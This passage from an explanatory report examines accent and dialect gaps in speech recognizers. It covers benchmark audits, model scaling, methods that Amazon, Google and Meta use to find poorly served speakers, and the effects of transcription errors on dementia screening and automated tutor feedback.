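A more basic objection is that the 16 systems are not successive versions of one product. Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and the OWSM team wanted an open reproduction of Whisper. Whisper users lost no accuracy when Meta released MMS. For users, it matters more whether the best available system has improved, and whether the product they depend on has switched to a worse one. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge the different aims, but reply that developers with other goals still use benchmarks to check that their systems haven't become much worse at ordinary transcription.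 They attribute the gap to these checks mostly covering standard English.

### What the makers tested

Metzger and colleagues counted the datasets that the makers of the ten families had used to test English recognition, according to their technical reports. Of 61 such evaluations, 12 used a dataset explicitly concerned with accent diversity. The reports for WavLM (Microsoft's system), MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual included none of these 12. Makers will not notice that a new system has become worse on Nkore-accented English if nobody tests it on such speech.

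A different definition would change the count somewhat. The 12 do not include the Whisper developers' test on CORAAL, a collection of interviews with Black Americans, or NVIDIA's test on Casual Conversations, a dataset designed for measuring fairness. Adding both would make it 14 of 61. The count also can't include companies' unpublished tests.

Testing on a diverse dataset may not be enough either. MMS's makers reported an average over all of Common Voice, which covers many languages and in which minority accents of English are a tiny share. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, includes 29 hours of accented English from 15 European groups, so even a separate score on that part would be weak evidence of accuracy for Ugandan speakers.

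It is harder to show that missing tests caused the setbacks. MMS and Omnilingual fit the explanation, since their makers reported no accent-focused tests and both did much worse than older systems on some minority accents. But their makers also tried to cover very many languages, which could by itself have hurt performance on accented English. Canary-Qwen's makers used three accent-focused datasets out of nine, more than most, and it still got worse for Nkore speakers. A proper test would compare one maker's recognizers from before and after it started testing on accents.

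### Larger models within the same family

Comparing sizes of the same model avoids some of the problems of comparing models from different makers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, the 2026 comparison of nine open recognizers, includes three model families in more than one size. It groups the recognizers by the role of their language model. Wav2vec 2.0 has no language model, the three Whisper models learned one from their training transcripts, and the other five use a large language model already trained on text.

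The five systems with a language model pretrained on standard written English did not show a simple bias toward speakers of standard English. On Common Voice, the highest WER for any accent was 1.8 to 3.7 times the lowest in these five systems, and 3.2 to 5.3 times in the Whisper models. On Fair-Speech, the set of voice commands from paid American speakers, wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest WER ratio between ethnic groups, but its WERs were high for every group, from 26% to 42%.

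The effect of size differed between families:

| Model | Lowest and highest WER by accent | Ratio | WER for Black and white speakers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.3%, 20.3% | 3.2 | 18.6%, 10.5% | 8.1 |
| Whisper medium | 4.2%, 13.2% | 3.2 | 12.4%, 9.8% | 2.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6%, 19.0% | 5.3 | 10.2%, 9.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 4.1%, 11.1% | 2.7 | 11.0%, 3.0% | 8.0 |
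| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.4%, 8.0% | 1.8 | 8.5%, 2.8% | 5.7 |
| Granite 2B | 3.1%, 10.4% | 3.3 | 13.4%, 10.0% | 3.4 |
| Granite 8B | 4.3%, 16.1% | 3.7 | 12.1%, 7.6% | 4.5 |

Both gaps narrowed with model size only in Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR. The larger Whisper models nearly closed the gap between Black and white speakers, but the largest one had the widest accent gap of all nine recognizers. In IBM's Granite, both gaps grew. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* nevertheless describes the larger Granite model as fairer by ethnicity, because the ratio of the highest group WER to the lowest fell from 2.5 to 2.3. That ratio compares Black speakers with the group that had the lowest WER, which was never white speakers.

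Whisper's accent gap grew because large-v3 sometimes invented text, including phrases repeated in a loop. On Indian-accented recordings, its inserted words equaled 9.6% of the words spoken, compared with 1.5% for the medium model. Without insertions, the error rate for Indian accents would have fallen with each increase in model size, from about 14% to 12% and then 9%. Larger models were apparently better at identifying words, but large-v3's invented text more than cancelled the gain.

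Each family has only two or three sizes, and models within a family sometimes differ in more than size. Whisper large-v3, for example, divides sound into 128 frequency bands instead of 80. But if scale reliably closed accent gaps, the gaps should have shrunk with size in Granite and Whisper too.

### Accent tests published in 2026

Later tests include recognizers that the 16-system comparison left out, including Qwen3-ASR, which Alibaba described in a 2026 technical report. These tests all still find accent gaps, but their results differ on how large the gaps are and which accents the systems recognize worst.

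*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled comparison of natural speech. In it, 156 people with 14 accents acted out customer-service calls, all recorded on the same platform. The recordings were new, so they could not have been in the training data of the 12 open recognizers tested. In every system, the worst-served accent had a WER about two to three times that of general American English. The larger Qwen3-ASR had the lowest average WER, with 5.0% for general American speakers and 11.1% for Scottish ones.

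The effect of model size also depends on the recordings. On these calls, the smaller Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 5.6% for general American and 12.4% for Singaporean, its worst accent, a ratio of 2.2. The larger model had the same ratio, although on Common Voice its ratio between the worst and best accents was a third lower than the smaller model's. Whisper large-v3, which had failed badly on Indian accents in Common Voice, had a WER of 11.9% for Indian speakers on these calls, below its average.

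The 12 recognizers averaged 10.1% for speakers of AAE, 8.8% for Southern US speakers and 7.1% for speakers of general American. The gap between Southern and general American speech was thus more than half as large as the three-point gap between AAE and general American. This fits the earlier suspicion that some of the gap in the 2020 audit was regional. However, the comparison included only ten speakers each of AAE and Southern English, and nine of the ten AAE speakers were women.

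Results for Scottish English are the most contradictory. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on YouTube videos in six accents, and 12 of the systems had their highest error rate on Scottish English. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had a WER of 34% for Scottish speakers and 8% for Indian speakers. But each accent was tested on different videos, some of which may be noisier or harder for other reasons, and the test has no standard accent for comparison.

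In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) at the British bank NatWest found almost no disadvantage for Scottish speakers. They had 90 people read short questions about their finances, added various kinds of noise and ran the recordings through 11 recognizer setups. In nine of these, the WER for Scottish speakers was no higher than for speakers from southern England. Reading aloud may have softened their accents.

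One of the two exceptions was the larger Qwen3-ASR. When it received a whole recording, its WER was 11.4% for Scottish and 11.8% for southern English speakers. When it processed the audio in one-second pieces, to imitate a live assistant, the figures rose to 22.2% and 12.9%, a gap of about nine points. An audit that tested the model only on whole recordings would have missed this gap.

The strength of an accent matters as well as its origin. For *CARB*, Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) had people from around the world read the same short answers, and three English tutors rated the strength of each accent. The average WER across eight recognizers was roughly twice as high for heavily accented speakers as for native speakers. However, the speakers recorded themselves with their own equipment, and the tutors often disagreed in their ratings.

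Public benchmarks are beginning to include more accents. *AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with more than 100 African accents of English. *ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open ASR Leaderboard as comparing 86 systems on 12 datasets. In May 2026, the leaderboard added private recordings of American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian speakers. Keeping the recordings private makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

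Many setbacks would still be hard to see in the new leaderboard scores. According to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the site publishes one average for American accents and one for all others, and deliberately omits scores for individual accents. Two of the six non-American datasets are Indian. If a new system's WER rose by six points on both and stayed the same elsewhere, the non-American average would rise by only two points. The default ranking would not change, because it leaves out the private recordings.

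## Company methods for finding badly served speakers without accent labels

The audits described so far used speakers whose accent or background was on record. A company that runs a voice assistant has millions of hours of speech but rarely knows its users' accents, and privacy rules may forbid inferring them. Most recordings also have no human transcript, so the company can't calculate their word error rate (WER). It has to find the badly served group before it can measure the gap. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at Amazon, Google and Meta published methods for finding such groups or for measuring the gap afterwards. Work from 2026 tests or extends some of these methods.

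### Amazon's ZIP codes and voice clusters

In 2022, Amazon's researchers compared two ways of finding a badly served group of speakers in speech from a commercial voice assistant (*Toward fairness in speech recognition*). For the first, they estimated each user's ZIP code from the device's location and, for each demographic category in the US census, grouped the ZIP codes where that category made up at least 75% of residents. To compare the groups across 4.5 million hours of untranscribed speech, they used the recognizer's confidence score, which estimates the probability that its transcript is correct. They kept one category, which they do not name, with especially low scores. Its 431 ZIP codes, out of 41,696, had an average confidence 11.7% below the overall average.

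The second method ignored location and used only the voice:

1. A neural network converts the start of each recording, where the user says the wake word, into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-sounding voices.
2. The researchers combine each speaker's embeddings into one.
3. The K-means algorithm places 50 center points among the embeddings and assigns each speaker to the nearest, which gives 50 clusters.
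4. The 10% of clusters with the lowest average confidence become the badly served group.

The researchers then measured WER on smaller sets of speech with human transcripts:

| | ZIP-code group | Voice clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.8% | 10% |
| WER compared with everyone else | 41.7% higher | 65.0% higher |
| All three human transcribers disagreed (group, everyone else) | 26.2%, 16.9% | 16.7%, 11.8% |

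Amazon published only relative gaps. If everyone else had a WER of 10%, the ZIP-code group would have 14.2% and the voice clusters 16.5%.

The voice clusters look better on both group size and error gap, but the two results come from different datasets. Amazon's researchers also picked both groups for their low recognition confidence, which makes some gap almost certain. Sorting speakers into 50 groups and keeping the worst five will find people with more errors, whether the cause is accent, age or background noise. The researchers did not analyze who was in the clusters.

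A later Meta study, *Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (Veliche and Fung, 2023), suggests that accent may not be the main trait such clusters capture. Veliche and Fung plotted voice embeddings of speakers who had reported their own demographic details. Men and women separated most clearly. Native speakers from outside the US also separated from non-native speakers, but regional accents within the US overlapped. Auditors who find a badly served cluster therefore have to listen to its recordings to identify the cause.

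A company that looks for low confidence scores could also miss a group whose dialect the recognizer often rewrites with high confidence, for example by changing "I be in my office" to "I'll be in my office."

The disagreement among transcribers matters because Amazon's reference transcripts came from the same process. When at least two of the three transcribers agreed, their version became the reference, and otherwise a fourth person decided. If transcribers are less familiar with a group's speech, the references for that group will contain more mistakes, and those mistakes will account for some of the measured gap. The researchers suggest that human transcribers and recognizers may both make more errors on a group's speech because they have had too little exposure to it.

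### What Amazon's repairs did to the gap

Amazon tested two ways to reduce the gap for the ZIP-code group, using a different recognizer with an initial gap of 56.3%. The first was oversampling, which raised the group's share of the training data from 0.8% to 9.0%. A stronger recognizer, rather than people, transcribed the added speech. The second gave the recognizer an extra input indicating whether the speaker belonged to the group, so it could process the sound differently for those speakers.

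| Training | Gap | Group's WER | Everyone else's WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | – | – |
| Oversampling | 46.2% | 5.0% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Group membership as input | 38.5% | 10.0% lower | 1.6% higher |
| Both | 40.0% | 9.0% lower | 1.6% higher |

The gap narrowed partly because everyone else's transcripts got slightly worse. If their WER had stayed the same, the gap would have been 48.5% with oversampling and 40.7% with the extra input. Most of the narrowing therefore came from better transcripts for the group, but its test set had only two hours of speech and Amazon gives no margins of error, so the difference between the two methods could be partly chance.

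The researchers were surprised that combining the repairs brought no further gain. They suspected that ZIP codes poorly predicted how people talk, so they trained a classifier to recognize the group from sound alone. It assigned only 40% of the added utterances to the group, so the oversampling had apparently added many people who sounded like speakers outside it.

Such mixing also makes the gap look smaller than it is for the people affected. If 40% of the people in those ZIP codes spoke a badly recognized variety and the other 60% had the same WER as the rest of the country, a 56% gap for the ZIP codes would mean a gap of about 140% for speakers of that variety.

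### Clusters as a training aid at Meta

Veliche and Fung cut 22,000 hours of public Facebook videos into ten-second segments and sorted these into 50 voice clusters. For privacy reasons, they could not use ZIP codes or speaker embeddings taken from voice-assistant recordings. During training, the recognizer received a segment's cluster number nine times in ten and "unknown" the rest of the time. In use, it always receives "unknown", so nobody has to analyze the user's voice to assign it to a cluster.

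They tested the result on voice commands from 867 people who had stated their accent and ethnicity:

| Speakers | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Native, US Midland | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Native, US West | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Native, US Northeast | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Native, US South | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Non-native | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Native, outside the US | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| White | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Black | 8.7% | 8.3% |

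Every group improved, which Veliche and Fung count as a gain in both fairness and robustness. But the gap between Black and white speakers stayed at 2.5 points, and the ratio of their error rates rose slightly because white speakers improved proportionately more. Non-native speakers improved least. The gap between native speakers from outside the US and Midland speakers, however, fell from 6.4 points to 5.7.

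Other attempts to reduce disparities through training have had the same difficulty. Meta's *A new resource to help measure fairness in AI speech recognition systems* reports that further training on the company's Casual Conversations dataset did not significantly reduce the gaps between groups. Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterCorrect*, adapted part of a recognizer to each demographic group separately and then merged the results, with corrections for people who belong to two groups. Average WER fell, but the gap did not always shrink.

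### Google's dialect classifier

Google's researchers wanted to improve recognition of African American English (AAE) but had little suitable speech to work with. Their recognizer handled short voice searches, while the available AAE recordings were mostly long interviews. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used those interviews to find AAE among Google's untranscribed recordings. One of the researchers, Zion Mengesha, also co-authored the 2020 audit.

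They trained a classifier to score how much a clip sounds like AAE. Its positive examples were about 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube videos. Its negative examples were American recordings from Common Voice and 18 hours of YouTube videos in mainstream English. Including YouTube videos in both sets was important because a classifier trained only on CORAAL and Common Voice could learn to tell interviews from sentences read aloud, rather than AAE from mainstream English.

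The researchers applied it to searches from Southern regions where AAE is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. About 8.4 million utterances, or 1.8% of the untranscribed data, scored at least 0.7, the threshold for counting as AAE. The researchers transcribed these with a larger recognizer and used them to train the voice-search recognizer further.

| Training speech added | Mainstream WER | AAE WER | Relative gap |
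|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| South and large cities | 5.2% | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Large cities only | 5.4% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| South only | 5.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

With all the added speech, the WER for AAE fell by half a point. That is a 7.7% reduction in the group's errors, which is the improvement a user would notice. Garg and colleagues also report it as a 38.9% reduction in the disparity, a larger percentage because the gap had been only 1.3 points. (Their abstract gives 38.5%, which fits the rounded error rates better.)

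Training on Southern speech alone left the smallest gap, and Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that location helps to select better data. But that recognizer had a higher WER for both groups than the one trained on all the data. Its gap was smaller mainly because the WER for mainstream speakers rose by 0.3 points. A company that chose between the two recognizers by disparity alone would pick the one that is less accurate for both groups.

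To check whether the improvement came from handling the sound better, the researchers compared two- and three-word phrases that occurred in both test sets, much as the 2020 audit had done. After the extra training, the WER on these phrases went from 2.1% to 1.8% for AAE clips and from 1.2% to 1.3% for mainstream clips. Recognition of AAE therefore improved even on identical words, although the surrounding speech could still differ.

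### How classifier errors distort the estimate

Precision is the share of the clips a classifier selects that belong to the target group, and recall is the share of the group's clips that it finds. Garg and colleagues emphasize the results on 100 clips with human labels, where Google's classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 94.7%. On their full labeled set, precision was 79.4% and recall was only 30.6%, so the classifier missed about two-thirds of the AAE clips.

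Low precision makes a gap look smaller, because mainstream clips get mixed into the group. If a fifth of the clips in Google's AAE test set were mainstream speech with the usual WER of 5.2%, the measured average of 6.5% would mean that the real AAE clips had a WER of about 6.8%. The true gap would then be 1.6 points instead of 1.3.

Low recall can have the opposite effect. The clips a classifier finds are likely to have the strongest dialect features, and recognizers tend to do worst on those. If the missed 70% had a WER of 5.5%, the average for all AAE clips would be about 5.9%, and the gap would shrink to 0.7 points. But the classifier could miss varieties that differ from its training examples, and the recognizer might do especially badly on those. Without labels for the missed clips, we can't tell which way the estimate is off.

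Precision also depends on how common the dialect is. A classifier that finds 90% of AAE clips and wrongly selects 2% of the others has a precision of 98% when half the clips are AAE, but only 70% when 5% are. This is one reason to restrict the search to places where many people speak the dialect, as Google did.

The same classifier selected both the training data and the test data, so the measured gain applies to speech that it can identify as AAE. Speakers it misses may have gained less or nothing. Garg and colleagues recommend testing on speech that the classifier did not select.

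### Meta's regression for word errors

Once a company has a group, from labels or a substitute for them, it still has to decide whether a raw gap reflects the group or something else. Liu and colleagues at Meta proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression for this in 2021. A Poisson distribution describes counts of events, here the word errors in one utterance. The expected count follows the equation

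log(λᵢⱼ) = log(Nᵢⱼ) + μ₍group of i₎ + rᵢ + θ·xᵢⱼ

where λᵢⱼ is the expected number of errors in utterance j by speaker i, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of words in its reference transcript. The term log(Nᵢⱼ) is an offset, meaning that its weight is fixed at one, so an utterance twice as long has twice as many expected errors. The fixed effect μ is the same for everyone in a group. The random effect rᵢ makes one speaker easier or harder to recognize than another, and it comes from a bell curve centered on zero whose spread the model estimates. Finally, x holds possible confounders, such as noise or age, and θ their effects.

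Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

λ = N × exp(μ) × exp(r) × exp(θ·x)

If exp(μ) is 0.05, a typical speaker in that group has a WER of 5%, or an average of half an error per ten-word utterance, when the confounders are at zero. A speaker with r = 0.4 has about 1.5 times as many errors. Dividing one group's exp(μ) by another's gives the ratio of their typical WERs with everything else in the model held equal.

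An invented example shows what the adjustment does. Each group says 1,000 words, some in quiet and some in noise, and the cells give errors and words:

| | Quiet | Noisy | Raw WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, group A | 20 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 18% |
| First test, group B | 80 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 12% |
| Second test, group A | 60 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 18% |
| Second test, group B | 20 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 18% |

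In the first test, group A's raw WER is 1.5 times group B's. But both groups have a WER of 10% in quiet and 20% in noise, so the gap disappears once the regression includes noise. In the second test, group A does worse in both quiet (12% against 10%) and noise (24% against 20%), although the groups' raw WERs are equal. The regression would show that group A's WER is 1.2 times group B's under the same noise conditions.

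Liu and colleagues simulated the first situation with two groups that had the same true WER. A confounder that raised errors by about 11% affected 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. Comparing raw WERs produced a statistically significant gap in 83% of trials, while the regression produced one in 5%, the rate expected by chance.

Accounting for speaker effects mostly widens the margin of error. On the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, men's raw WER was 0.86 times women's, and on the "other" part it was 1.34 times. Both differences, though opposite in direction, were statistically significant when Liu and colleagues ignored who was speaking. With speaker effects included, the ratios hardly changed (0.88 and 1.28), but neither remained significant because the two parts have only 40 and 33 speakers. The interval for the second ratio ran from 0.93 to 1.76,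 which is compatible with either no gap or a large one.

What to put in x depends on which question the analysis is meant to answer. Herron and colleagues note that in Fair-speech, people from poorer backgrounds are more likely to have noisy recordings. Adjusting for noise shows whether the recognizer works equally well for richer and poorer speakers when their speech is equally clear, but no longer whether poorer users get equally good transcripts overall.

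Liu and colleagues adjusted for the text by adding a numerical summary of each reference sentence, to separate the effect of what people say from the effect of how they sound. In a comparison between dialects, this adjustment could hide errors caused by grammar, which an auditor also wants to find.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, adapts the method to audio language models. Liu counts insertions separately, because substitutions and deletions cannot exceed the number of words spoken, and takes the summary of each sentence from the model under test. On the "other" part of LibriSpeech, the method reduced the raw male-to-female ratio for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio from 1.16 to 1.02. Liu tested only gender, so it is not yet known how the method behaves with accents. A recognizer stuck in a loop can also add dozens of words to one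 utterance, far more than a Poisson model predicts, so the margins of error could still be too narrow.

Turning the regression into a single fairness score can undo its benefits. The public leaderboard in *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) uses the regression but gives the best-served group 100 points and the worst-served group zero, however far apart they are. Groups with WERs of 5%, 6% and 7% receive 100, 50 and 0, the same as groups with WERs of 5%, 25% and 45%. The fairness score also falls as a gap becomes more statistically significant, so testing more speech could lower it even if the recognizer stayed the same.

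### Removing accent information from a recognizer

One way to make a recognizer treat accents more equally might be to stop it from detecting them. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tested this idea on a small version of wav2vec 2.0, using 100 Common Voice clips in each of seven accents. The network represents each clip as a list of 768 numbers, or a point in a 768-dimensional space. Parekh found eight directions in that space from which a simple classifier could identify the accent 96% of the time. He then halved each clip's component along those directions before the recognizer produced its transcript.

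The average WER rose slightly, from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-recognized accents widened from 21.3 to 21.7 points. WER rose by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, but fell by 0.1 for US speakers.

These changes are tiny. If the clips averaged ten words, the increase in disparity would amount to about four errors. Parekh gives no margins of error, and he did not test whether weakening eight random directions would do similar damage. The result is better evidence that this repair failed to help than that it caused harm.

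Parekh's explanation is still plausible. The features that distinguish accents overlap with those that distinguish words. The vowel one speaker uses in "pin" can be the vowel another uses in "pen", so a recognizer that can't distinguish the two speakers may confuse the words. Amazon's result fits this explanation, since giving the recognizer a speaker's group reduced errors for that group.

Training a model to ignore the speaker has not worked much better. *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026) found differences between groups in the first layers of the speech models it examined. Further training meant to hide the speaker's identity in the later layers left those differences about as large. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) separates a consistent shift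 in how a model represents a group's speech sounds from random scatter. It concludes that scatter is probably the greater obstacle to fairness, and removing an accent's average shift would not reduce that scatter.

An "accent-blind" recognizer is therefore not necessarily fair. A company that builds one would still need accent labels, or a substitute for them, to check whether the gap had closed.

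### What companies publish about accents

In *Amazon Transcribe* (2024), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports a test of its US English speech recognizer on 65 groups defined by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect. Word accuracy, measured by F1, was at least 92% for every group. F1 balances the share of transcribed words that are correct against the share of spoken words that the transcript includes.

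Such a minimum rules out a disastrous result for any of the 65 groups, but the gap between groups could still be large. If the best-served group had an F1 of 98% and the worst-served 92%, the worst-served group would have four times the error. The test may also have used easier recordings than the 2020 audit, which included Amazon's recognizer, so comparing the two can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

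The newer version, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe*, applies to the service as of May 2026 and covers more than 100 languages and regional varieties. It says US English has "the most extensive demographic fairness testing" and warns customers not to assume the same accuracy in other languages.

Microsoft's *MAI Transcribe 1 Model Card*, for a 2026 recognizer, reports WER on a multilingual benchmark and emphasizes consistent quality across 25 languages. Consistent quality across languages does not establish consistent quality across accents within a language.

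The speech-recognition company Speechmatics calculates WER for separate groups of speakers, using Common Voice, Casual Conversations and CORAAL. Outsiders can obtain the same recordings and check the results. The figures appear in marketing material that compares its product with competitors', so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

AWS advises customers to test its recognizer on their own recordings. A call center that does so will usually face Amazon's original problem, because it has plenty of recordings but does not know its callers' accents.

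## Decisions built on machine-heard speech: dementia screening, tutor feedback and hiring

Many organizations pass the transcripts from their speech recognizers, unread, to a second program that looks for signs of dementia, scores a tutor's teaching or rates a job applicant. That program can treat groups unequally even when their word error rates (WERs) are equal. In a British test of dementia screening, the software wrongly flagged healthy multilingual people about two and a half times as often as healthy monolingual people, although the two groups' WERs were similar. Equal scores can also mislead. In an American tutoring program, Black and white tutors got almost the same automated scores, but the same software rated the Black tutors higher when given accurate transcripts.

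### Dementia screening in the UK

People with dementia tend to repeat themselves, pause longer and use fewer different words, so software may be able to detect the condition from speech. In CognoMemory, a screening tool from Sheffield, people answer 14 questions from a virtual agent aloud, at home or in a community center. Some questions test memory, such as what has been in the news or which school the person went to. For others, they describe a picture, read aloud or complete a verbal fluency task, which usually means listing as many words of one kind as possible.

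In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the screening tool works equally well for people who speak English as an additional language. They collected 263 hours of speech from 1,395 people. They trained the tool on 974 monolingual English speakers, of whom 56 had dementia, 150 had mild cognitive impairment (a lesser decline that often leads to dementia) and 768 were healthy. The test groups contained 421 healthy people, including 202 multilingual speakers recruited through four community centers in Sheffield and Bradford.

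The team compared three kinds of classifier, each of which labels a person as healthy, mildly impaired or living with dementia. One used measurements of the sound. Another used word counts from a machine transcript, and the third consisted of language models trained further on the same transcripts. The language models were the most accurate, with these results:

| Healthy test group | People | Average age | Labeled mildly impaired | Labeled with dementia | Total wrongly flagged |
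|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, younger | 163 | 48 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Monolingual, older | 56 | 83 | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Chinese, Sheffield | 47 | 56 | 18% | 10% | 28% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 54 | 24% | 7% | 31% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 52 | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Somali, Sheffield | 54 | 41 | 25% | 12% | 37% |

With the groups pooled, the software's false positive rate, the share of healthy people it labels as impaired, is 13.2% for monolingual speakers and 33.2% for multilingual speakers. If it screened 1,000 healthy people from each group, 200 more multilingual than monolingual speakers would have to worry about dementia, and perhaps undergo further tests, because of the way the software handled their answers.

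A flag would also be less likely to be correct for a multilingual person. Suppose each group included 100 impaired people as well as the 1,000 healthy ones, and the software detected 80 of the 100 in each group. Then 80 of the 212 monolingual speakers flagged would be impaired (38%), compared with 80 of the 412 multilingual speakers flagged (19%). The 80 is an assumption. Pahar and colleagues could not measure how many impaired multilingual people the tool would detect, because those they approached did not speak enough English to complete it. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false positives, but nobody knows how many more cases the tool would miss.

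The pooled gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Multilingual speakers had 3.25 times the odds of a false positive, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 5.3. The interval is approximate because Pahar and colleagues estimated the number of people flagged by multiplying each group's size by its percentage of wrong labels. The order of the four multilingual groups means little, since a percentage based on 50 people has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

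Some of the people counted as healthy may have had an undiagnosed impairment. The study excluded anyone with a diagnosed neurodegenerative condition, but people from ethnic minorities in the UK face extra barriers to getting a dementia diagnosis. Still, the multilingual groups had average ages between 41 and 56, so undiagnosed dementia is unlikely to account for much of the 20-point gap. Age does not explain the gap either, because the younger monolingual group was of similar age and had the lowest false positive rate.

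The test may even have favored the multilingual speakers. When the team tested a fifth of the Somali group, for example, the training data also included the other four-fifths, all labeled healthy. A classifier could have learned that people who talk like the Somali participants are healthy. A tool trained without any speech from a community might do worse with its members.

### Similar transcripts, different decisions

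Pahar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in word error rate (WER) between monolingual and multilingual speakers (p = 0.14). On its own, this is weak evidence that both groups were transcribed equally well, because only 349 people had a human transcript to score against, including eight South Asian speakers from Bradford and six from Sheffield. Whisper had a WER of 60% for Somali speakers and 39% for healthy monolingual speakers, a difference most users would notice.

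The stronger evidence comes from NVIDIA's NeMo, the recognizer that produced the transcripts for the classifiers. Its word error rate was 39% for healthy monolingual speakers and between 37% and 43% for the multilingual groups. A difference of at most four points can hardly explain why one group had more than twice as many false positives, unless NeMo lost more important words for that group. This could easily have happened, since it got about four words in ten wrong for every group. Pahar and colleagues could have checked by running the classifiers on the human transcripts they had.

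The results point instead to what people said and how they phrased it. The performance of the classifier that used only sound did not differ significantly between the two groups, but both kinds that used text showed significant differences on five tasks: the questions about news and school, the two fluency tasks and reading aloud. A person may list fewer words in an additional language, or choose different ones, without having a poor memory.

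A related test suggested the same. The team trained software to predict scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common 30-point test of memory and thinking. Using text instead of sound reduced the typical error from 1.8 points to 1.5 for monolingual speakers but left it at 2.4 for multilingual speakers. The software had learned word patterns mostly from monolingual speakers, and these were of little help in predicting multilingual speakers' scores.

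Place names may be one cause of misclassification. In answers about news and school, the words that most distinguished people with dementia were often place names, while healthy monolingual speakers also named politicians such as prime ministers. South Asian participants often named the places they came from, such as Pakistan and Lahore. A classifier that associates place names with dementia could therefore mislabel a healthy person who mentions going to school in Lahore. This is a hypothesis, because the team compared word lists and did not test whether removing the place names changed any labels.

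Training data may matter as well. When Pahar and colleagues trained classifiers on DementiaBank, a public collection in which people describe a picture, those based on sound also did worse for multilingual speakers, wrongly flagging 42% of them on average, compared with 30% of monolingual speakers. Pahar and colleagues call this a stronger bias than before because it affected every kind of classifier, but the 12-point gap is smaller than the 20-point gap in the main test.

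### The South Yorkshire result

South Asian speakers in Sheffield and Bradford had similar total false positive rates, but the wrong labels were more severe in Sheffield. The language models gave the dementia label to 25% of the Sheffield group and 7% of the Bradford group. Pahar and colleagues attribute this difference to accent, because Sheffield is in South Yorkshire and Bradford is in West Yorkshire, where South Asian speakers pronounce English distinctively.

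There are good reasons to doubt that accent explains the difference. The difference is only about nine people. The language models received only text, so an accent could affect them only through transcription errors, and just six people in the Sheffield group had a human transcript that could reveal such errors. The Somali and Chinese participants also lived in Sheffield, where the study describes speech as having a South Yorkshire accent, but only 12% and 10% of them got the dementia label. The two South Asian groups may have differed in education, fluency in English or the topics they talked about. Comparing monolingual speakers from Sheffield and Bradford would be a better test of the accent itself.

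### Automated feedback for tutors

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, ran the same classifier on human and machine transcripts. They worked with an American nonprofit whose tutors teach mathematics online to small groups of ninth-grade students, mostly from low-income families. Whisper transcribes each session, and a language model called RoBERTa labels each of the tutor's utterances with one of six "talk moves", which are ways of getting students to think and take part, or with none. For example, a tutor who asks "Do you agree with Juan that the answer is 7/10?" is getting students to relate to another student's idea. Coaches use counts of these moves to help tutors improve.

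The researchers matched 6,286 utterances by 18 Black tutors with the same number by 16 white tutors. Their method was much the same as that of the 2020 audit of commercial recognizers, except that they also matched for background noise. Whisper's word error rate was 48% for Black tutors and 39% for white tutors.

Ezema and colleagues then improved on the 2020 test of identical phrases, in which the surrounding speech could have influenced the result. They cut each shared phrase out of its recording and ran Whisper on the fragment alone. The error rate was still higher for Black tutors, at 46% against 41%. This measure counts insertions in the denominator, so it cannot exceed 100%. The result strengthens the case that the sound of the recordings causes the gap, although matching for noise does not remove every difference between microphones.

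To find out how these errors affected the feedback, the researchers used 7,292 utterances that experts had labeled by hand, from 13 Black and 13 white tutors. The table gives the share of utterances with a talk move:

| Who labeled the utterances, and from what | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, from human transcripts | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| RoBERTa, from human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
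| RoBERTa, from Whisper's transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Switching from human to machine transcripts removed 53 talk moves per 1,000 utterances from the Black tutors' count and 24 from the white tutors', which shrank the Black tutors' lead from 3.3 points to 0.4. Someone who looked only at the final scores would conclude that the feedback treated both groups equally.

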